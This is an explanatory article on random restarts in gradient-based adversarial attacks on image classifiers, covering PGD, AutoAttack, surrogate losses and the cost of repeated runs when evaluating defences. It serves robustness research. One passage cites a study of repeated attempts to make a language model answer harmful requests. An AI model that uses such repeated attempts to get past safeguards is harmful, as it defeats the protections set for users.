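# Random restarts in gradient-based adversarial attacks: what they cost, and how attacks can reuse earlier runs

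## The attack, its restarts and how success is counted

An adversarial attack is a method for finding a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model get it wrong. For example, shifting each pixel of a photograph by an amount no person would notice can make a neural network that recognised a cat report a truck. The strongest attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how changing each pixel affects the network's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The attack then moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. On some images, this search succeeds from one starting point and stalls from another, so testers run it again from new random points. These repeat runs are called random restarts, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. Each restart can take as much computation as the first run and usually uses nothing that earlier runs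 computed.

People who break into deployed systems seldom use gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points to abundant evidence that they use simple tactics. Gradient attacks are mainly a research tool, and researchers mostly use them to test defences, which are networks trained or modified to withstand small changes to their inputs. Not all of these researchers are concerned with malicious attackers. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has a more than 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes, and a deliberate search is more likely to expose the failure.

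A weak attack makes a defence look safer than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In 48 cases, they measured lower accuracy under attack than the defence's developers had reported, and in 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. In the worst case, a classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy on test images under attack fell from the reported 64.25% to zero.

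Years of this work have not produced reliable defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position* that robustness to small bounded changes remains largely unsolved, while the field's attention has moved to language models, whose discrete text inputs make gradient methods less effective. Gradient attacks work best on images, because pixel values are continuous.

### The problem an attack tries to solve

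The original image is $x$ and its true class is $y$. The network turns an image into logits, one score $z_i$ per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the network assigns it a class other than $y$, its distance from $x$ is at most a small number $\epsilon$, and every pixel has a legal value, usually between 0 and 1. The last two conditions define the allowed region, or epsilon-ball.

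The most common measure of distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, so the condition is that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses $\epsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Image files store brightness in 256 levels, so each pixel can change by up to eight levels.

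The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the whole network, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Testers assume this much knowledge because security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even when its design leaks, and because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one.

An attacker would like to maximise misclassification itself. But misclassification is either 0 or 1, flat almost everywhere, and a flat function has no useful gradient. The attack therefore maximises a stand-in, the surrogate loss $L$:

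$$\max_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Finding out for certain whether an adversarial example exists is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. What remains is local search.

### One run of projected gradient descent

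The standard local search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of a defence. They also used it to build one. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples that PGD generates as training goes on. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y))\big).$$

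Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far every pixel then moves. The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the nearest point of the allowed region, which for this norm just means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs. Nobody has bothered to change it.)

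Suppose an image has two pixels, $x = (0.50, 0.20)$, with $\epsilon = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.06$, so the first pixel may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. For pixel values $a$ and $b$, the loss is $3a - 10(b - 0.23)^2$ and its gradient is $(3,\ -20(b - 0.23))$. The random start is $(0.53, 0.27)$.

The gradient at the start is $(3, -0.8)$, with signs $(+1, -1)$. The first step leads to $(0.59, 0.21)$. Both values are within range, so the projection changes nothing.

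The gradient there is $(3, 0.4)$, with signs $(+1, +1)$, so the second step leads to $(0.65, 0.27)$. The first pixel is now outside the allowed region, so the projection clips it to 0.60, and the run continues from $(0.60, 0.27)$.

The highest loss in the region is at $(0.60, 0.23)$, but this run never reaches it because the step is fixed at 0.06 and the second pixel keeps alternating between 0.27 and 0.21. Auto-PGD (APGD), a later version that sets the step size automatically, addresses this kind of problem.

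Two older attacks are roughly special cases of PGD. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of length $\epsilon$ from the original image. The basic iterative method takes many small steps from the original image, so it is nearly PGD without the random start. Mądry and colleagues drew their starting points uniformly from the allowed region. This makes restarts possible, because a deterministic attack that always begins at the same place gives the same result every time.

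### What the attack maximises

Four surrogate losses matter for what follows. The most common is cross-entropy, the same quantity that training usually minimises:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. It rewards any fall in that probability, whichever rival class gains from it. This is not quite what an attacker needs. If the true class has probability 0.30 and nine rivals share the rest equally, the cross-entropy is 1.20 and the prediction is still right. If the true class has 0.45 and one rival has 0.55, the cross-entropy is only 0.80 and the prediction is wrong.

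The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, follows the decision directly:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

The margin loss increases as the score of the strongest wrong class approaches that of the true class, and it becomes positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the two losses do equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly better on some.

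Both depend on the scale of the logits, though. Multiplying every logit by ten changes no prediction, yet it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy all but vanishes, and at larger scales the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to be immune to this:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

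where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$ list the classes from highest logit to lowest. The numerator is the margin again. Dividing by the gap between the first and third logits cancels the scale, and it rewards points where the top two classes are nearly level and the third lies well below them. For a correctly classified image the value lies between −1 and 0.

The targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class $t$:

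$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}.$$

The loss rewards raising $t$ above the true class, but not bringing another class level with the true class. The new denominator avoids a zero gradient when $t$ is the third-ranked class. In that case, the old denominator would equal the numerator, so the loss would stay at −1.

A four-class example shows the effect of scale. The true class has the highest logit, and the targeted loss aims at the third-ranked class.

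| Loss | Logits 4, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 0.00005 |
| Margin | −1 | −10 |
| DLR | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Targeted DLR | −0.86 | −0.86 |

The effect is large on real networks too. One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. APGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.67%, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%. The second attack also made more runs, so the loss may not explain the whole gap. But when they divided the network's logits by a constant, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness. The defence had been relying on gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist.

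### Repeating the run

For a chosen loss, the full procedure for a test set is as follows, where $K$ is the number of steps per run and $R$ is the maximum number of runs per image.

```
for each test image x that the network classifies correctly as y:
    for r = 1 to R:
        draw a random starting point x_0 in the allowed region
        for k = 1 to K:
            x_k = project(x_(k-1) + alpha * sign(gradient of L at x_(k-1)))
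            if the network's prediction for x_k is not y:
                keep x_k, mark x as broken, go to the next image

robust accuracy = images classified correctly and not broken / all test images
```

Gowal and colleagues give nearly the same algorithm but allow the loss to change from one run to the next. Strictly, $R$ runs contain $R - 1$ restarts, but many papers call them $R$ restarts. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points has proved effective.

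An image counts as broken if any run breaks it. This is the right rule for a worst-case test, because a single adversarial example proves that the image can be broken, and anyone can check the example by feeding it to the network. Testers therefore have to combine runs image by image. If one run breaks 40 images out of 100 and a second run also breaks 40, including five that the first missed, the robust accuracy is 55%, although each run alone would give 60%.

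Measured robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as runs are added, because the images that $R + 1$ runs break include all those that the first $R$ broke. It is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly at every point of the allowed region. An image that $R$ runs fail to break may still have an adversarial example that none of them reached. Lower bounds require mathematical certification, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues leave out of their leaderboard because its bounds often fall far below the true figure.

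The CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) shows how far the upper bound can move. Its developers first measured a robust accuracy of 57.4%. An attack of 100 steps without restarts gave 57.2%, so longer runs barely helped. AutoAttack later gave 54.92%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. His test covered only 1,000 images, so it has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Chance may explain part of the difference from AutoAttack's result, but it is less likely to explain the drop from 57.2%.

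On an undefended network, by contrast, restarts may add nothing. In the tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*, from the SecML-Torch library, a standard CIFAR-10 network misclassifies all 20 sample images after a single 20-step run, so two more runs cannot add any successes.

The counting rule assumes that the network always gives the same answer for the same image. Some defences add random noise to their own computation. If such a network is queried often enough, it will eventually misclassify even an unaltered image, so each extra run would lower its score by chance alone. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by fixing the noise in advance for each attack. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers.

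### AutoAttack

The same rule, that any success counts, also lets testers pool different attacks, and AutoAttack does exactly this. Its four parts run in a fixed order, each only on the images that have survived so far:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss makes one such run for each of nine wrong classes.
3. The targeted fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, again for nine wrong classes.
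4. *Square Attack* (2019) uses no gradients at all: it alters square patches at random positions, keeps the alterations that help, and may query the network up to 5,000 times.

The parts do not contribute equally. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is more*, switched them on one at a time against four defended networks. On the three that did not obscure their gradients, the two APGD attacks accounted for almost every success. The fourth network did obscure its gradients, which can mislead attacks that rely on them. There, adding Square Attack, which does not use gradients, raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

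AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, and recent papers that rely on it include *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026). But the accuracy it reports is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and another attack can match it if restarted enough times. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of the 49 defences that Croce and Hein re-tested. The exception was a network whose developers had already attacked it with a variant of PGD, using 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and the two results differed by 0.03 percentage points.

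## Why one starting point is not enough

PGD increases the loss from its starting point until it stalls at a local maximum, a point in the allowed region from which no small move raises the loss. If there are several local maxima, different starts can end at different ones. Gowal and colleagues show that this happens even in a very simple network with a single input value, three classes and logits that are straight-line functions of the input.

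Let the true class be 0, and let $\delta$ be the change to the input, anywhere from −1 to 1. Suppose that

$$z_1 - z_0 = 0.8\delta - 0.9, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -\delta - 0.9.$$

(The numbers are invented, but the shape is theirs.) Class 1 never overtakes the true class, because its gap is at best −0.1. Class 2 overtakes it when $\delta$ is below −0.9. The margin loss is the larger of the two gaps, so its graph is a V with its minimum at $\delta = 0$. A run that starts above zero climbs to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is −0.1 and the prediction is still correct. A run that starts below zero climbs to $\delta = -1$, where the loss is +0.1 and the attack succeeds. One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time.

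This V shape is typical of linear models. The maximum of several straight lines is always a convex function, meaning its graph curves upwards, and the cross-entropy of a linear model is also convex. Convex functions reach their highest values at the edges of a region, and in many dimensions an allowed region has very many corners. Several of these corners can be local maxima of different heights, and the gradient at the starting point does not indicate which is highest.

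Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input value. When an adversarial example existed, two PGD runs found one 96.16% of the time. This fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Testers most need PGD on well-defended networks, but these tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so PGD does worst on them.

The MultiTargeted attack keeps the random starts but changes the loss. Each run picks one wrong class $t$ and maximises $z_t - z_y$. In a linear model, this loss is linear in the input and has no local maximum below the global one, so one run per wrong class always finds an adversarial example if one exists, wherever the runs start. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

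### Many peaks of nearly equal height

Deep networks are far from linear, so the loss inside the allowed region could be too irregular for any local search. Mądry and colleagues tested this in 2017 by running PGD on individual images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used 100,000 random starts per image and continued each run until the cross-entropy stopped rising. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

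For any one image, the final losses fell in a narrow band without outliers, whether or not the network was adversarially trained. Adversarial training moved the band much lower. Two endpoints were about as far apart as two random points in the allowed region, and the changes they made to the image were nearly at right angles. The endpoints were separate local maxima, since the loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between them, although it stayed well above its value at a random point.

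The distance between two random points is easy to work out. Draw two changes $u$ and $v$ independently, with every pixel value uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Each value has mean zero and variance $\epsilon^2/3$, so the difference $u_i - v_i$ has variance $2\epsilon^2/3$. Adding up $d$ pixel values gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u - v\|_2^2 = \frac{2d\,\epsilon^2}{3}, \qquad \|u - v\|_2 \approx \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2d}{3}}.$$

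A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so $d = 3072$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the distance between two random starts is about 1.42, with a standard deviation of only about 0.015 because the sum has so many terms. The large number of terms also keeps the angle within a degree or two of 90°, since the products $u_i v_i$ are positive as often as negative and nearly cancel.

By this measure, the endpoints were as unrelated as points picked at random. Two random corners of the region would lie $\sqrt{3}$ times as far apart, so the endpoints were probably not at corners, and many pixels must have stopped short of their limits. Pixel distance is only one measure of variety. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) instead chooses starting points that differ in the logits they produce.

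Based on the narrow bands, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they allowed that isolated higher ones might exist. This has held up rather well for networks trained by their method. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked such a network on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 45.32% with five 100-step PGD runs, while AutoAttack gave 44.45%.

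### Why equal peaks can still decide the result

Extra runs help more than would be expected if every peak is about equally high. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell from 93.2% with one run of 40 steps to 90.4% with 20 runs. With 100 steps per run, it fell from 91.8% to 89.3%. The network classified 98.8% of the unaltered images correctly, so the first 40-step run caused it to misclassify another 5.6% of the images, and the other 19 runs together added 2.8%.

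The two findings are consistent because success depends on crossing a threshold. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and at least one of the other nine must have a probability above 0.1. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct when the cross-entropy is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, since the true class then has more than half the probability. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. If one wrong class has nearly all of it, the prediction changes at about 0.69.

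Three images in that last situation might each have a band of final losses only 0.04 wide. If runs on the first image end between 0.30 and 0.34, no number of restarts will break it. If runs on the second end between 1.50 and 1.54, the first run is enough. If runs on the third end between 0.67 and 0.71, some starts break it and others do not. Restarts change the measured accuracy only through images like the third, whose band contains the threshold.

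When such borderline images are about equally common across the tested models, restarts lower all the scores without changing their order. In two comparisons, restarts left the order mostly unchanged. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attacked image models that use standard attention and others that use a variant called differential attention. Three random starts per image raised the success rate on both kinds, and the models with differential attention remained more vulnerable overall. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders, which are networks that turn inputs into numerical features. The ranking hardly changed between one start and five, with a rank correlation above 0.97.

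One run may be enough for a tester who only wants to know which of two similar models is more robust. But one run is unreliable when one of the models has a defence that makes the search itself harder.

### A defence that restarts exposed

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of pairs of unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. Both take less computation because they need no adversarial examples in training.

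Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, re-tested all three. They tuned the step size and number of steps before adding restarts, so their results separate the effect of tuning from that of restarts. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that survived. The last column uses 10,000 runs per image on MNIST and 100 on the other two datasets (Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet).

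| Network | One run, default settings | One run, tuned settings | Many runs, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |

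On MNIST, tuning the attack lowered logit squeezing's score by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0, so a single run would not have shown how weak the defence was. On CIFAR-10, most of the drop came from tuning, which raised the number of steps from 10 to 400 and doubled the step size. Using 100 runs lowered the score by only another 5.3 points.

Running the attack more times also changed the ranking of the models. On MNIST, adversarial training looked slightly better with logit pairing than without it after one tuned run, but slightly worse after 10,000 runs. Each figure has a sampling error of about one point, so the final order may be due to chance, but logit pairing no longer showed an advantage.

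To see why restarts worked, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima close together. They also ran PGD 10,000 times on single MNIST images and drew histograms of the final loss. For some images, only runs from a good starting point pushed the loss past 2.30, which guarantees that the attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues had looked for such outliers in similar histograms for a different network and found none.

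The gradients in these networks seem to have pointed correctly toward higher loss, but they led only to low local maxima. One piece of evidence is that SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from loss values alone, did no better. A single SPSA run left accuracy at 44.8% for clean logit pairing on MNIST and 54.1% for logit squeezing. A local maximum stops any method that searches locally, and the remedy is to start from a different point.

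### A hundred starts that changed little

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier that processes each image in up to 16 steps, using what it has processed so far to determine which part of the image to attend to next. They attacked it with PGD targeting a random wrong class, with $\epsilon = 16/255$.

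With runs of 100 steps, accuracy was 47.76% from one start, 47.27% from ten and 47.09% from a hundred. With runs of 1,000 steps, it was 46.74%, 46.09% and 45.78%. One run of 1,000 steps lowered accuracy more than a hundred runs of 100 steps, with a tenth of the computation. Accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.2 points on two conventional networks tested in the same way when the number of starts rose from one to a hundred.

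Even with results this stable, the attack was still missing many adversarial examples. Zoran and colleagues also tried a single run of 250 steps with Adam, an optimiser that sets the size of each pixel's step from a running record of past gradients, and accuracy fell to 36.83%. Accuracy on the two conventional networks also fell, to at least eight points below where it stood after a hundred runs of 1,000 steps.

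The Adam attack also started with much larger steps and shrank them in stages, while the PGD attack kept its steps at 1/255. The step sizes may therefore explain the Adam attack's better results as much as the optimiser does. Either way, the hundred PGD runs shared a weakness unrelated to their starting points.

### When one term outweighs the other

Ma and colleagues traced another shared weakness to the loss. The margin loss $z_{max} - z_y$, where $z_{max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, has two terms, and its gradient is the sum of theirs:

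$$\nabla_x (z_{max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{max} + \nabla_x(-z_y).$$

Suppose raising a pixel's value lowers the true class's logit quickly and the rival's slowly. The sum then favours raising the pixel. But the true class's logit may stop falling while it is still above the rival's, whereas lowering the pixel might have brought the rival's logit above it. Here one term dominates the sum and steers the attack in a poor direction, a problem Ma and colleagues call imbalanced gradients.

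Their margin decomposition attack deals with the terms separately before combining them. In run $r$, at step $k$, it maximises

$$\ell = \begin{cases} z_{max} & \text{in the first stage, if } r \text{ is even} \\ -z_y & \text{in the first stage, if } r \text{ is odd} \\ z_{max} - z_y & \text{in the second stage.} \end{cases}$$

The first stage takes 20 steps and the second takes 80. Each begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole allowed region, and gradually shrinks them to almost zero. The first stage can be seen as a search for a better starting point, and it accounts for most of the attack's success. On one defence, dropping the second stage lowered the success rate only from 45.18% to 44.53%.

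Four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients show how little restarts help. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 runs of 400 steps | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.48 | 70.70 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 68.64 | 64.10 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.86 | 56.00 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
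| Bilateral adversarial training | 60.95 | 64.08 | 39.39 | 36.61 |

The hundred runs used up to 40,000 gradient computations per image and still left accuracy at 1.6 to 1.9 times the figure AutoAttack gave. The rise in the last row must come from the settings or the sample, because extra runs never raise accuracy on the same images and the long attack covered only 1,000 images. AutoAttack also lowered all four scores below those from margin decomposition.

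These defences also passed the usual checks for misleading gradients. PGD beat one-step attacks, and it succeeded on every image once the limit on changes was lifted. Ma and colleagues also tried 100,000 random points for each image on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples.

They suspected label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a little probability, and tested this by adding it to standard adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Almost all of the apparent gain was therefore an artifact of PGD. Because the imbalance comes from training and can extend over large parts of the allowed region, a new random start usually lands where the imbalance is still present.

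### When the gradient itself is useless

On some networks PGD has no usable gradient, for instance because very large logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Croce and Hein found that PGD left accuracy at 90.2% on one such CIFAR-10 network, with either of two step sizes. Dividing the logits by a million lowered accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling. Where the gradient is exactly zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, so each restart only tests another random point.

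Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a stranger case in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an already trained classifier and adversarially trained only this front end, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely alters the image. It is fully differentiable and includes a shortcut connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

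Without the front end, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier had 0% accuracy under five PGD runs of 50 steps. With it, accuracy under the same attack was 88%, compared with 91% on unaltered images. AutoAttack's combined gradient attacks reduced accuracy only to 75%. Boytsov and colleagues then computed the gradient as if the front end were absent, which is reasonable because the front end's output is almost the same as its input. With this gradient, five runs of only ten steps reduced accuracy to 0%.

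Five starts are too few to prove that 10,000 would also have failed. But the same number of starts succeeded on every image once the gradient was right, so the starting points were not the obstacle. Attacks that don't use the model's computed gradient confirm this. Against the front end, Square Attack left 1% of images correctly classified, and a version of PGD that estimated the slope by changing pixels and measuring the loss left 5% from a single start. Estimating the slope from loss values had not helped against logit pairing.

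### When to change the start and when to change the attack

A new start helps when following the gradient from some part of the allowed region leads to an adversarial example. That part can be tiny, as with borderline images and networks whose loss has many small peaks. The smaller it is, the more runs a tester needs.

More starts don't help if the attack computes a bad direction or steps badly throughout the region they are drawn from, because every start then fails for the same reason. For example, Croce and Hein ran PGD from 100 starts per image on a set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, measuring changes by the $\ell_2$ norm (straight-line distance). In the worst case, PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was 64.8 percentage points higher than the best attack's.

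A tester may not be able to tell from the runs themselves which situation they are in. If a hundred runs all fail with similar losses, the network may be robust, or the attack may be going wrong in the same way every time. The tester can tell these apart only by trying a different kind of attack, and changing the loss is often the easiest option. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) started every run at the unaltered image, with no random starts, and switched from one loss to another partway through. It found that no single loss was reliable on every model. Compared with single-loss attacks, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it by 1.39.

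Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single run, then using any remaining computation for restarts. On the sequential-attention network, the 250 steps with Adam lowered accuracy about nine percentage points further than 100,000 steps of restarted PGD.

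## What independent restarts cost

Nearly all the computation in a gradient attack goes into the gradients. Each step requires one gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. A gradient takes about the same time in every attack of this kind, so *Diversity can be Transferred* measures an attack's computation as the number of steps per run times the number of runs. This product is the gradient budget, the maximum number of gradients a tester will compute for one image. The number actually computed depends on how soon the attack succeeds on that image.

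### Success and cost for one image

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single run breaks image $i$. PGD is deterministic after its random start, so a run succeeds exactly when its starting point leads to an adversarial example. The probability $p_i$ is therefore the fraction of the allowed region made up of such starting points, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

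All of $R$ independent runs fail with probability $(1-p_i)^R$, so

$$P(\text{broken within } R \text{ runs}) = 1-(1-p_i)^R.$$

A tester who stops at the first success makes run $r$ only if the previous $r-1$ runs failed, which has probability $(1-p_i)^{r-1}$. Adding these up gives the expected number of runs:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R}(1-p_i)^{r-1} = \frac{1-(1-p_i)^R}{p_i}.$$

If the image is unbreakable, $p_i = 0$ and the sum is $R$. For small $p_i$, a 95% chance of success requires about $3/p_i$ runs, which is about 3,000 runs if one start in a thousand works.

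### A thousand images

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly. A single run breaks each of 400 easy images with probability 0.9 and each of 50 borderline images with probability 0.05. The other 550 have no adversarial example in the allowed region. The tester allows up to 20 runs per image and, for simplicity, always completes all 100 steps of a run.

| Images | Broken by the first run | Broken by all 20 runs | Expected runs per image | Gradients |
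|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 360 | 400 | 1.1 | 44,000 |
| 50 borderline | 2.5 | 32 | 12.8 | 64,000 |
| 550 unbreakable | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| All 1,000 | about 362 | about 432 | 12.1 | 1,210,000 |

The attack computes 91% of its gradients on unbreakable images. The first run computes about 280 gradients for each image it breaks. By the twentieth run, the easy images have already been broken, and the attack computes 57,000 gradients on the remaining images to break about one more.

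The measured robust accuracy is 56.8%, while the true figure is 55%. About 18 of the 568 images that survived all twenty runs are breakable, so a survivor has about a 3% chance of being breakable, down from 45% before the attack. A tester who sees only the failed runs doesn't know this chance, because it depends on $p$. If the borderline images had $p = 0.005$ instead, nearly 8% of the survivors would be breakable.

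### When difficulty varies

Real images do not fall into three groups, and the spread of $p_i$ determines how quickly extra runs stop helping. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) studies this effect in language models' repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to make a model answer harmful requests. The same formula applies there: for any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over problems often shrinks much more slowly.

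The reason is that hard cases accumulate among the survivors. If breakable images have values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that survives $R$ runs is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^R\,dp = \frac{1}{R+1}.$$

After ten runs, 9% of these images survive. If every image had $p = 0.5$, only 0.1% would. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that when the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate after $R$ runs falls like $R^{-b}$. With $b = 0.5$, halving the number of breakable images that survive takes four times as many runs.

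Exact methods can count the images that survive an attack even though an adversarial example exists, at least on small networks. Tjeng and colleagues used a solver that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. They applied it to four MNIST networks with the same design, each trained to withstand a different $\epsilon$. The error rates below include images that the network gets wrong without any attack.

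| $\epsilon$ | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of PGD's survivors that were breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 4.0% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 16.1% |

More PGD runs would have reduced these shares, but some images were much harder for PGD to break than others. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the breakable images by the smallest change that would break them, and measured how often PGD succeeded from one random start. It nearly always succeeded when a small change was enough, but its success rate fell sharply as the required change approached $\epsilon$. When the required change is close to $\epsilon$, adversarial examples probably occupy little of the allowed region, so few starting points lead to one.

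### Four ways to lose computation

**Steps after success.** Once an image is broken, further steps on it cannot change its score. A simple check for success avoids these steps, but Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) did not check during a run. They ran PGD with a limit of 1,000 steps on a defended ImageNet network, and the images that broke took a median of three steps. Stopping at success used 29.1 million gradients in total, where running without the check would have used 38.7 million.

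A run can reach its final loss long before its step limit. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps give no better results. They concluded that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, saw the loss level off within 20 steps on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) found that each layer's computed values and their gradients also become nearly constant after a few steps, in some layers much sooner than in others. But Doldo and colleagues report attacks that succeeded on some images only after thousands of steps.

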